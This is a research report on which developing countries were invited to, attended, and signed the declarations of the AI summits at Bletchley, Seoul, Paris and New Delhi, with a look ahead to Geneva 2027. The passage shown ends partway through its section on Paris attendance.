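# Developing-country attendance and signatures at the AI summits, 2023–2026

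## The four summits and the terms used to compare them

The AI summits are international meetings where governments, technology companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss how to govern artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India have each hosted one since. India's, in February 2026, was the first in the Global South (Nolan, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). Each summit has produced a joint political declaration, and hosts have pointed to the countries listed under it as a sign of the summit's reach. These lists are easy to overinterpret, especially when it comes to developing countries.

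The summit series has no charter or members. In January 2025, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) called it an "improvised sequence of summits" in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* and said that the choice of hosts, the staffing and the selection of participants were still unsettled. They saw some merit in the loose arrangement, since governments had managed to meet regularly without a formal framework. Eighteen months later, in a paper with the same title, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) still found informal governance, host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat. Governments attend at the invitation of that year's host, whereas every UN member state has a seat in the General Assembly by right.

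Countries volunteer to host in a similarly informal way. During the Bletchley summit, the UK announced that South Korea would co-host a "mini virtual summit" within six months and that France would hold the next in-person one, according to the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023). The Swiss cabinet simply stated that it intended to host the fifth summit, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025). The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists the dates as 21 and 22 June 2027, in Geneva. The Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* reports that, according to Swiss officials, the United Arab Emirates and Japan would also like to host.

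| Summit | Date | Host | Co-host or co-chair | Official name | Main declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | – | AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Declaration |
| Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea | United Kingdom | AI Seoul Summit | Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity |
| Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France | India | AI Action Summit | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet (the Paris Statement) |
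| New Delhi | 18–19 February 2026 | India | – | AI Impact Summit | AI Impact Summit Declaration (the New Delhi Declaration) |

"Main declaration" in the table means the text that was open to the widest group of governments. The definition matters most for Seoul, which produced two texts with similar names. Leaders agreed to the Seoul Declaration and its annex, and ministers agreed to the Seoul Ministerial Statement the following day, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Far more countries supported the ministers' text, so it is the one to compare with the other summits' declarations.

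Sources also disagree on the dates of the New Delhi summit. The heading of the declaration from the AI Impact Summit (2026) gives 18–19 February, as does Digital India's *More countries join the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*. The minister New Zealand sent gave the dates as 19–20 February, with related events from the 16th, in the *Report on Overseas Travel* (2026) from New Zealand's Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE). The table uses the host's dates.

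### What a non-binding declaration is

The four summit texts are non-binding declarations, in which governments state shared views and intentions without taking on legal duties. They are not treaties, and no parliament ratifies them. In this report, "signing" and "endorsing" a declaration both mean allowing one's country to be listed beneath the text.

A government can endorse a summit declaration without committing to the projects that go with it. On 5 February 2025 the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments sit, asked them in writing whether the European Commission should endorse the Paris Statement for the Union. The procedure closed the next evening with every delegation in favour. The notice of the result, the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), has the label "NBI", for non-binding instrument. Italy voted yes but said in an attached statement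 that it would decide later whether to join one of the initiatives, a platform and incubator for public interest AI, citing a lack of detail.

The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) went to delegations on 7 February as a text "to be adopted" in Paris. For EU members at least, the wording was settled before the summit opened. A year later, a revised draft of the New Delhi text, in the Council's *AI Impact Summit Declaration 2026*, had the placeholders A, B and C where the endorsing countries' names would go.

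New Zealand's released Cabinet papers give a fairly candid account of what one government gets, or owes, by signing a summit text. Shane Reti, its science minister, told colleagues the New Delhi text was a "non-binding consensus communique". By his account in the MBIE report, endorsing it served New Zealand's aim of being present while international expectations about AI were still forming. New Zealand had earlier joined the Bletchley Declaration, in October 2024. In *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety*, Judith Collins, the minister responsible, said this was consistent with the approach Cabinet had already confirmed, and she announced no resulting rule or spending.

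The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, has AI Principles that MBIE's 2024 Cabinet paper *Approach to work on Artificial Intelligence* classes as "soft law". Nobody enforces the principles, but governments that adhere to them face strong expectations to carry them out, and the OECD regularly assesses their progress. The Bletchley, Seoul and New Delhi declarations provide for no such assessment, so a signatory faces even less pressure. That pressure comes mainly from other governments and its own public, who can point out that it agreed.

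The list helps the host, though. A week after Bletchley, the British government told Parliament that the signatories represented a majority of the world's population and economy (UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). That claim depends on large developing countries being on the list, whatever part they played in the meeting.

### Invited, represented, at what rank, and signed

News reports, and sometimes the hosts, treat four separate facts as one. For example, the UK government release from the first day of the Bletchley summit describes the same set of names as countries "endorsing" the declaration, attendees who "signed" it, and countries "represented".

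The differences are simple once stated:

- **Invited** means that the host asked the government to come. The government may decline, or accept and then not turn up.
- **Represented** means that somebody attended on the government's behalf. An ambassador or a mid-level official is enough.
- **Delegation rank** is the office of the most senior person a government sent, from a head of state or government down through vice-presidents and deputies, ministers, and junior ministers or officials to ambassadors.
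- **Signed** means that the country is on the list under the declaration. A capital can approve this without sending anyone.

New Zealand and Chile at Bletchley show why it is useful to keep these terms separate. On 29 October 2023, three days before the summit, New Zealand officials still expected to go. Their ministry was discussing with the British what level of representation would be appropriate, since New Zealand had only a caretaker government at the time, according to RNZ's *New Zealand representatives to join world-first global AI summit* (2023). Two days later, the list of confirmed attendees in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) included New Zealand but not Chile.

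The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists Chile and omits New Zealand under the heading "The countries represented were", whereas the list of confirmed attendees does the reverse. Apart from the host and the EU, this swap is the only difference between the two lists of governments. The lists are equally long, so anyone who compared only the totals would conclude that every confirmed government had come and signed.

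New Zealand had no representative at the summit and so did not sign, according to RNZ's *A.I safety commitment signed by 29 countries, NZ not present at summit* (2023). IT Professionals NZ's *Responsible AI toolkits launched as nations release the Bletchley Declaration on AI* called the reason for not signing unclear but suggested the pending change of government as a possible cause, which fits with what officials had said the week before. Chile's case is less clear. The declaration's heading implies that someone attended for Chile but gives no name or rank. Chile may have confirmed late, or the British list may have been incomplete.

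New Zealand's later history also shows that signing a declaration, attending a summit and sending a minister are separate facts. It was absent from the Bletchley summit but joined the Bletchley Declaration nearly a year later, on 23 October 2024, so a signature does not prove attendance. It is also among the signatories of the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which opens with "We, the Ministers of" and a list of countries. Yet according to MBIE's *Proposed Overseas Travel* (2026), New Zealand had no ministerial representation at Bletchley, Seoul or Paris, so being listed in a ministerial statement is poor evidence that a country sent a minister.

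Countries also sometimes attend without signing. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, China took part in person in Seoul and joined the discussions on the day of the ministers' session, but the release does not list it as a signatory. A country may be missing from a list of signatories because it refused to sign, because its government had not approved the text in time, or because it did not attend, and the list alone does not show which.

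### The four regions and the counting rule

The counts cover 105 countries in four regions, and "developing country" is shorthand for any of them:

- Africa: the 54 African members of the United Nations, North Africa included.
- Latin America and the Caribbean: 33 countries.
- South Asia: Afghanistan, Bangladesh, Bhutan, India, Maldives, Nepal, Pakistan and Sri Lanka.
- Southeast Asia: Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Thailand, Timor-Leste and Vietnam.

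The regions could reasonably be drawn differently. The UN's statisticians, for example, place Iran in Southern Asia. China, Fiji and Kazakhstan are developing countries by many definitions but lie outside all four regions, so their signatures are not counted.

Singapore is in Southeast Asia but is not one of the ten because it belongs to the core group, the mostly rich participants that appear in both the Bletchley statement on testing AI models (UK government, *Safety Testing*, 2023) and the Seoul leaders' declaration. Including Singapore in the regional figure would make it seem that Southeast Asia had a place in those smaller meetings, when only this wealthy city-state did. This report therefore lists Singapore's attendance and signatures separately.

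A few of the 105 countries, including Chile, Uruguay and Brunei, are high-income by the World Bank's measure. They remain in the group because the comparison is between regions, and because the Bank revises its income classes every July. Costa Rica moved into the high-income class between the Paris and New Delhi summits. If countries were included by income, a region's share of signatories could change just because the Bank reclassified a country. Cases where a country's wealth affects the interpretation are noted in the text.

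A country counts as a signatory if it is on the official list for the main declaration. Each country counts once, whatever its size. International organisations on the lists, such as the EU, do not count as countries. This report uses the lists to calculate two measures. *Regional coverage* is the share of a region's countries that signed a given declaration. *Retention* is the share of one summit's developing-country signatories that also signed at the next. India counts in South Asia throughout, but it co-chaired the Paris summit and hosted the New Delhi one, so its signatures there are weak evidence of how open those summits were to other countries.

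Signatory lists can also grow. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined the New Delhi Declaration after 21 February 2026, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The copy that India's embassy in Belgrade posted online includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala, so counts based on Indian official sources could differ. The New Delhi counts include all three countries and use a cut-off of 24 February 2026, the date of that announcement.

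### Which official records exist

Signatures are the best-documented of the four facts, since every main declaration has an official list of countries. Attendance is much patchier.

Bletchley is the best documented of the four summits. Its records include the declaration, the list of confirmed governments, which doesn't give delegates' names or ranks, and the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), which counts about 150 representatives, including those from industry, academia and civil society. No similar list of governments seems to exist for the later summits. The sources for Seoul are the summit texts, the British note about China, and a remark by the Australian government (2024) on how many other countries took part. The Australian figure implies one more country than the ministers' statement lists. The extra country could be China, but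 the figure could equally be a mistake.

The figures for Paris are round numbers. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) refers to participants from over 100 countries, including companies and civil society as well as governments. The Australian government's *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* says Australia joined "over 90 other countries". Both figures may be right, but neither shows whether a particular country, such as Bolivia, attended.

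The New Delhi figures are of the same kind. Reti's report to Cabinet gives totals of over 100 participating countries and more than 45 ministers. It is more useful on New Zealand's own delegation, since it names the minister, the three others who travelled, and the diplomats who helped in New Delhi. Papers like this can establish who attended for a single country, if its government releases them.

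The largest gap is at the invitation stage, because no host appears to have published the full list of governments it invited. A country missing from a summit's records may therefore have declined, accepted but sent nobody, or never been invited.

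## How the hosts chose whom to invite

Each host drew up its own guest list and did not have to explain its choices. Apart from Bletchley's list of confirmed governments, the evidence of who was invited comes mostly from the summit declarations, assuming that each host invited every government that endorsed its text. That assumption is shaky because a government can endorse a declaration without sending anyone. The declarations also do not show which governments declined an invitation and did not sign.

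| Summit | Reported size | Governments of the four regions that the host evidently asked | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | About 150 people | Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda | Official attendee list; inference for Chile |
| Seoul | No firm figure | Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda | Inference from the ministers' statement |
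| Paris | Participants from over 100 countries | India, as co-chair; others only by inference from signatures | Official statement, with no list of governments |
| New Delhi | Participants from about 118 countries | Only by inference from signatures | Press report |

### Bletchley: about a hundred places

Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, opened formal preparations in early September 2023. Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representatives for the summit, took the plan to other governments and to AI companies, according to the UK government's introduction to the event. *Government reveals AI Safety Summit Ambitions*, a notice published that week by the trade body techUK, said "key countries" had already been invited.

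Under the published criterion, the summit would gather "a small number of countries", along with academics, civil society groups and companies, "who have already done thinking in this area". The area was frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and above all the dangers that people would misuse such models or lose control of them.

The other limit was space. Clifford wrote that there would be around 100 attendees because the venue was small and the organisers wanted a tightly focused meeting (UKTN, *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'*, 2023). He expected a rough split between cabinet ministers, company heads, academics and civil society. An even four-way split would have left about 25 places for ministers, close to the 27 governments on the official list. Viscount Camrose, a technology minister, called the size limit a "downside of Bletchley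 Park" but said it made his department disciplined about whom to invite (UKTN, *AI Safety Summit attendees*).

The limit on attendance was flexible. The UK government's chair's summary put the final number at approximately 150, 50% more than planned, so the hosts could have fitted in a few more delegations if they had wanted to.

Before the summit, the government arranged four official events for people who would not be attending, in partnership with the Royal Society, the British Academy, techUK and the Alan Turing Institute, all British institutions. It also held question-and-answer sessions on social media, open to the public worldwide. No part of this programme was designed for governments that had not been invited.

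Outsiders could not check the guest list while it might still have changed. Two weeks before the summit, campaigners at The Citizens, a non-profit group, asked the technology department for the names. The department replied that "we do not confirm attendees this far in advance", according to Byline Times' *Transparency Seems to Die a Death at the Government’s AI Summit*. Part of the list had probably been settled for weeks by then. UKTN, citing the start-up publication Sifted, reported that six EU members had been invited by 7 September: France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. These six are the only EU members on the official list of 31 October. It is unclear whether the hosts had also settled on the developing countries that early.

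The UK government's list has 120 entries: 27 governments, 46 academic and civil society bodies, 40 companies and industry groups, and seven multilateral organisations. Seven of the governments come from the four regions: Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda. Chile is an eighth if its appearance in the declaration means that it was also invited. Including Chile, the total is eight of 105 countries, with three from Africa, two from Latin America and the Caribbean, one from South Asia and two from Southeast Asia (not counting Singapore).

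### Why these eight

The British government does not appear to have given a reason for inviting any of the eight individually, but it did publicly defend inviting China. In a speech on 26 October, quoted by MR Online, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, argued that no serious AI strategy could leave out "the world's leading AI powers". Camrose made much the same case to UKTN. That reason can hardly explain Rwanda's invitation.

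The published criterion does not predict the list well either. One rough test of which governments had "already done thinking" is membership of the two main AI policy groups of the time, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which had 29 member states. *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, a post by Sumaya Nur Adan for the Centre for the Governance of AI written shortly before the summit, names the Global South members of each. Six of those countries are in the four regions (Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, India, Mexico and Senegal), but only Brazil and India were on the British list. Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda were also on the list, although they belonged to neither group.

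Population fits the list better, since the invitees include the most populous country in each of the four regions (Nigeria, Brazil, India and Indonesia) and the second most populous in Southeast Asia (the Philippines). A host that wanted to invite few countries and still claim to speak for much of humanity would choose roughly these.

The invitations to Kenya, Rwanda and Chile need another explanation, and the evidence for one is only suggestive. During summit week the UK government announced AI for Development, a programme with other donors, in a release that quoted ministers from Kenya and Rwanda. The chair's summary valued the collaboration, which focused on Africa, at £80 million. Participants at Bletchley mentioned the Santiago Declaration, a recent Latin American text on AI named after Chile's capital. India had an extra claim to an invitation because it was about to chair GPAI. These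 countries were already working with Britain or were visible in AI diplomacy, which is a plausible reason for inviting them, but the hosts did not give this reason.

### South Africa and the "Africa snubbed" report

In a preview published less than two weeks before the summit, UKTN predicted that South Africa would attend alongside Canada, Brazil and India, but gave no source. South Africa is missing from both the attendee list and the declaration, so the prediction was wrong. The country may still have been invited, because neither document would show an invitation that Pretoria declined.

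*Africa snubbed at global AI safety summit*, a piece by Katusiime in Uganda's *The Independent*, made the opposite mistake, saying that African leaders and African technology firms "were not invited". The official list contradicts both claims. It includes Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, as well as Rise Networks, a Nigerian company. It also includes the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, oddly under academia and civil society. If "leaders" meant presidents, the list does not show whether they were invited.

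Still, the complaint is more accurate than the sentence. Fifty-one of Africa's 54 countries, including Uganda, were not on the list. Katusiime suggested that this was partly due to the gap between rich and poor countries in how they develop and use AI, which fits a summit about frontier models. Makerere University's AI lab in Kampala was working on malaria diagnosis from blood smears, advice for small farmers and datasets for East African languages.

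A week after the summit, Wendy Hall and Trisha Ray wrote in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) that the inclusion of low- and middle-income governments was remarkable, but that Global South representation outside government was "middling at best". They partly blamed the process, because non-government guests learned of their places a month or less beforehand, while a British visa took three weeks on average and travel funding was hard to find.

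The list supports them. The National University of Córdoba in Argentina is the only entry from the four regions among the 46 academic and civil society names, apart from the African Commission, which is an intergovernmental body. Argentina's government was not on the list.

### Seoul: nearly the same guests

The second summit had a different format. Leaders met by video on the first day, with Sunak and President Yoon Suk Yeol as co-chairs, and digital ministers met in person on the second, according to the UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The hosts' three priorities were safety, innovation and inclusivity. They defined inclusivity as sharing AI's opportunities and benefits fairly, which is separate from how many governments are invited.

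For lack of an attendee list, this section uses the countries that endorsed the ministers' statement. There were 26 besides Britain. All but Mexico had been on the Bletchley attendee list or, in Chile's case, named in the Bletchley Declaration. The hosts probably started from the Bletchley list, though this is an inference from signatures.

It is unclear why the hosts added Mexico. Mexico belonged to both the OECD and GPAI, so its omission in 2023 was strange, and the hosts may have been correcting it. South Korea had a tie to Mexico through MIKTA, a diplomatic group that also includes Indonesia, Turkey and Australia. All five MIKTA countries endorsed the ministers' statement, which suggests that this tie may have mattered, but the other four had already been at Bletchley.

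It is unclear whether Brazil was invited to Seoul. It attended Bletchley but does not appear in the Seoul statement. The Australian government's count of participating countries is only one higher than the number of signatories, and China attended without signing. If that count is right, Brazil did not attend. The hosts may have left Brazil out, but they otherwise kept closely to the Bletchley list, so it seems at least as likely that Brazil declined an invitation.

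### Paris and New Delhi: wider doors

France abandoned the small format. Paris drew participants from over 100 countries, not all of them representing governments, compared with 28 countries at Bletchley. EA Crux Project's *International AI Safety Summits*, a wiki-style page, puts the number of participants at over 1,000. The source is weak, but the order of magnitude is believable and would make Paris at least six times the size of Bletchley.

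Little is known about how France chose which governments to invite. India was included as co-chair. For other countries in the four regions, the signatures show which governments France reached, but not which others it invited or whether it applied any criteria. The best guide to the number of governments may be Australia's remark that it joined over 90 others, which would leave out about half the members of the United Nations.

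About 118 countries took part in New Delhi, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026). This is consistent with the New Zealand minister's earlier report of over 100. The public could register for the wider event and visit the exhibition, which made this summit the most open of the four to individuals. Ministers still needed an invitation to speak for their countries.

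India does not seem to have screened governments by political alignment. The endorsers that The Pioneer named include Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Myanmar, whose government much of the West shuns. They also include Ethiopia, Nepal, Peru, Senegal, Sri Lanka and Tanzania, none of which were on the British list in 2023.

China is also among the endorsers, so India must at least have asked Beijing to endorse the text. It is less clear when and at what level India invited China to the meeting. Pakistan is a better test of how India chose whom to invite, because India had obvious reasons to leave it out. The Pioneer named Bhutan, Nepal and Sri Lanka as endorsers, but not Pakistan. However, the newspaper gave only part of the list, and even a complete list would not show whether India had withheld an invitation or Pakistan had refused one.

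### Small meetings or broad ones

The increase from 28 countries to over 100 is a rough test of an argument Adan made before the first summit. She wrote that most of the important early talks on AI took place in clubs of rich countries, and that policymakers preferred this for three reasons. Small groups of similar countries agree faster. Few countries host the companies that build the leading models, so few need to coordinate. And rules that begin in a small group can spread, as the EU's data protection law did, or the global minimum tax, which started in the OECD and the G20 and grew to more than 130 countries. Adan accepted that close-knit talks have their place, but argued that policymakers undervalued the benefits of including more countries.

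The summits give only limited support to the argument that smaller meetings reach agreement faster. The 28 countries at Bletchley agreed a declaration on the first day, while 88 countries and organisations had endorsed New Delhi's by the end of the summit week. Such declarations are non-binding and officials negotiate them in advance, so the number of guests hardly affects the speed of agreement.

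The choice of guests matters more once governments are asked to do something. On the second day at Bletchley, a smaller group of countries and companies produced the summit's most practical result, a plan for governments to test new models before release. The chair's summary also records bolder ideas, such as requiring developers to prove a model safe before deploying it, or testing models during training. Participants left those for later summits, even though the guest list was short.

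The second reason, that few countries build frontier models, is true. Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible for the next summit, has said that the United States and China hold about 90% of the world's AI capacity, according to cash.ch's *Schweiz setzt auf minimale internationale KI-Regulierung*. But no host has invited only the countries that build these models. Britain, for example, also invited Kenya and the Philippines.

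Adan replied that AI capabilities spread as development gets cheaper, so different countries will matter later. She also argued that for some risks, one country's failure can expose every other country, for example if it doesn't stop the publication of a biological design tool that helps people build weapons. This is a good argument for including many countries eventually, but a weaker one for inviting every country to the first meeting. To justify that, it also has to assume that countries left out early are harder to bring in later.

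She had evidence for that premise. Rich countries led the negotiations on the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, and both seem to have faltered because the excluded countries distrusted them. We can't tell from the summits whether the premise holds. Seven of the eight developing countries at Bletchley endorsed the ministers' text in Seoul, as Adan would predict, but they were also the ones the hosts invited again. Each host also wrote a new declaration instead of recruiting widely for the old one, so nobody has really tried the alternative of agreeing on rules in a small group and then getting other countries to adopt them.

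Adan also warned that excluded countries would drift towards rival coalitions, and pointed to an AI study group that China had announced within BRICS, its bloc with Brazil, Russia, India, South Africa and others. The hosts seem to have accepted some of this argument. China attended the Bletchley summit, where many participants agreed that frontier risks required them to "look beyond traditional groupings", according to the chair's summary. Parallel efforts continued, and the same summary mentions several, including China's own Global AI Governance Initiative. But China later signed the New Delhi text alongside the United States, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the world had already split into two AI blocs.

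She is right that Britain's approach left a gap in expertise. People in developing countries label much of the data that AI companies use, and they face problems that rich countries seldom see. Participants at Bletchley discussed biased datasets and developing countries' limited access to the technology, but the list included only one university from the four regions, so any expertise the South contributed had to come almost entirely from government delegations.

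The small format does worst on fairness. Adan argued that because AI products affect everyone, everyone should have some say in the rules. Britain answered that its summit covered only frontier risks and that existing international processes were better suited to addressing bias, disinformation and job losses. The existing efforts it cited included the OECD and GPAI, which have very few developing countries as members. Countries such as Uganda and Bangladesh were therefore absent from the summit and from much of the existing work.

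The Paris and New Delhi summits included far more countries than earlier summits, but attendance alone does not show how much influence those countries had there.

### What Switzerland has said about Geneva

In New Delhi, President Guy Parmelin of Switzerland, which will host the 2027 summit, urged smaller nations to "organise" so that a few powers would not control AI governance, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. Officials said they chose the name "Geneva AI Summit" to reflect inclusivity and neutrality, according to ThePrint's *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights* (2026). By July 2026, the government intended to make participation by all, including developing countries, a focus of the event, Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) reports.

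Switzerland has been more specific about the rank of the people it plans to invite than about how many countries it will invite. In July Rösti said that Switzerland would invite the leaders of past host countries and of its own neighbours, and mainly the ministers responsible for AI from everywhere else. He wanted concrete results and thought ministers were more likely to produce them. Under that plan, India would be the only one of the 105 countries whose head of government was invited in that role.

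The plan may have shrunk since then. In August, *Riesen-Gipfel in Genf*, in the Swiss tabloid Blick, reported that the government had given up on a leaders' meeting to save money. cash.ch's *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz* (2026) reported that in September Rösti again preferred ministers to heads of government but still meant to invite representatives of the earlier hosts. Both accounts could be true if a few leaders come without a session of their own. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) estimates that the main event will cost about 6 million francs.

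None of these announcements gives the number of governments to be invited or the criteria for choosing them. A ministerial format could suit poorer countries because it removes most of the distinction between leaders who get their own session and everyone else. Geneva is also a practical location because most UN members already have diplomats there.

Involving countries in the preparations may matter as much as inviting them to the summit. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026), a consultation report to the Swiss government, tied the summit's legitimacy to an inclusive run-up with meaningful participation from the Global South. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications has since announced "Road to Geneva", a series of preliminary events and consultations open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. Britain's side events in 2023 gave uninvited governments no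 comparable way to take part.

The Swiss have been most guarded about money. In July, Rösti said he had reservations about a proposed UN fund to help developing countries build AI capacity, and that he did not want to make promises Switzerland might not keep. His government had recently cut its development spending.

Switzerland wants the summit to end in a joint declaration, which the United Arab Emirates would develop further as host in 2028, according to Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026). Linda de Ventura and 14 other Swiss members of parliament filed a motion asking the government to use the Geneva summit to start work on a binding international agreement on severe AI risks. Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reported in November that the government opposed the motion. For now, the governments that Switzerland invites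 can expect another non-binding text.

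## Who came, and at what rank

Each invited government decided whom to send. At the first three summits, most of the identified delegates from the four regions were ministers for technology or science. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister and co-chair of the Paris summit, was the only head of government among those identified. More leaders went to New Delhi, but India announced presidents, prime ministers or vice-presidents from only seven of the other 104 countries.

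The table gives the most senior delegate identified for each country. "Name unknown" means the government attended, or had confirmed that it would, but its delegate is unidentified. "Unknown" means it is unclear whether anyone came. "Not listed" means the country is missing from the official list for that summit. The table omits 84 countries because there is no firm evidence that they attended any of the four summits, although many probably sent somebody to Paris or New Delhi.

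| Region | Country | Bletchley Park | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | Côte d'Ivoire | Not listed | Not listed | Name unknown | Unknown |
| Africa | Ghana | Not listed | Not listed | Digital minister, name unknown | Maxwell Ababio, data protection official |
| Africa | Kenya | Name unknown | Not listed | Name unknown | Unknown |
| Africa | Mauritius | Not listed | Not listed | Name unknown | Navinchandra Ramgoolam, prime minister |
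| Africa | Morocco | Not listed | Not listed | Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni, digital minister | Unknown |
| Africa | Nigeria | Bosun Tijani, digital economy minister | Not listed | Bosun Tijani, digital economy minister | Unknown |
| Africa | Rwanda | Paula Ingabire, ICT minister | Name unknown | Digital minister, name unknown | Unknown |
| Africa | Senegal | Not listed | Not listed | Name unknown | Unknown |
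| Africa | Seychelles | Not listed | Not listed | Unknown | Sebastien Pillay, vice-president |
| Africa | South Africa | Not listed | Not listed | Name unknown | Unknown |
| Africa | Togo | Not listed | Not listed | Cina Lawson, digital minister | Unknown |
| Africa | Uganda | Not listed | Not listed | Unknown | Irene Karungi Sekitoleko, ministry engineer |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Bolivia | Not listed | Not listed | Unknown | Edmand Lara, vice-president |
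| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil | Name unknown | Not listed | Mauro Vieira, foreign minister | Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, president (announced) |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Chile | Name unknown | Not listed | Aisén Etcheverry, science minister | Unknown |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Guyana | Not listed | Not listed | Unknown | Bharrat Jagdeo, vice-president |
| South Asia | Bhutan | Not listed | Not listed | Unknown | Tshering Tobgay, prime minister |
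| South Asia | India | Name unknown | Name unknown | Narendra Modi, prime minister | Narendra Modi, prime minister |
| South Asia | Sri Lanka | Not listed | Not listed | Unknown | Anura Kumara Dissanayake, president |
| Southeast Asia | Indonesia | Name unknown | Not listed | Unknown | Kautsarina Adam, official |
| Southeast Asia | Philippines | Name unknown | Ivan John Uy, ICT secretary | Unknown | Unknown |
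| Reported separately | Singapore | Name unknown | Name unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### Bletchley Park and Seoul

Nigeria and Rwanda sent ministers to Bletchley Park. A photograph in Condia's *Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda to ensure AI safety with ‘The Bletchley Declaration’* shows Bosun Tijani, Nigeria's minister for the digital economy, and Paula Ingabire, Rwanda's ICT minister, among the guests. The UK government listed countries without naming delegates, so it is unclear whom Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya and the Philippines sent.

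Neither minister is named in AFP's caption to the second day's "family photo" of leading guests, published in The Jordan Times' *Political and tech leaders tackle AI safety at inaugural summit* (2023). The caption names eight people: Rishi Sunak, five representatives of other Western governments, and the heads of the European Commission and the United Nations. One of the five was Bruno Le Maire, France's economy minister, so for some countries a minister's rank was enough to be named.

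The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) is the official list of participants at Seoul. It names 20 governments, of which only India, the Philippines and Rwanda are from the four regions. Five developing countries that endorsed the ministers' statement are missing: Chile, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico and Nigeria. The account of the invitations above was therefore wrong to infer from their signatures that they attended. Brazil is also missing, so it very likely stayed away.

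Other sources support the short list. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji’s participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, names 19 governments as the main participants in the ministers' sessions. These are the British 20 minus Italy, which, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, had joined the leaders' session the day before. *Minister Lee Jong-ho of the Ministry of Science and ICT*, a report in the Korean newspaper The Asia Business Daily, also gives a total of 19 countries. The British list omits New Zealand, which by its own account sent no minister.

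Two higher figures are less convincing. The programme in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) refers to representatives of 30 countries taking part in the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks. Thirty may have been the number the hosts expected. Jocelle Batapa-Sigue's *DICT Philippines Participates in AI Seoul Summit* (2024) describes a gathering of ministers from 27 countries, but 27 is the number of countries that endorsed the statement. The five missing governments may have sent an embassy official or followed by video, but there is no sign that any of them sent a minister.

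Batapa-Sigue's account identifies the Philippine delegate as Ivan John Uy, secretary of the Department of Information and Communications Technology. The name "ministers' sessions" does not establish the rank of the Indian and Rwandan delegates, because Japan sent a parliamentary vice-minister to them. On the sidelines, he met a German state secretary, who was also below cabinet rank.

### Paris

France does not appear to have published a list of the visiting leaders. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that several dozen heads of state attended, but without names nobody can break that total down by region.

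Attendance is best documented for Africa. Dalberg's *The AI Action Summit 2025* (2025) reports that "leaders" came from Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Kenya, Mauritius, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal and Togo. It uses the word loosely, since the people it describes from Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda and Togo are digital ministers. Africa News Agency also reports a delegation from South Africa. At least ten of Africa's 54 countries were therefore represented, compared with three confirmed at Bletchley and one in Seoul.

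Only a few of these delegates can be named. Tijani represented Nigeria again. *Morocco Joins AI Action Summit, Backs $400 Million Initiative* (2025), a report by the Moroccan news agency MAP, covers Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni, Morocco's digital minister. Togo's digital minister, Cina Lawson, co-hosted an event in Paris with French partners, according to AFD, France's development agency.

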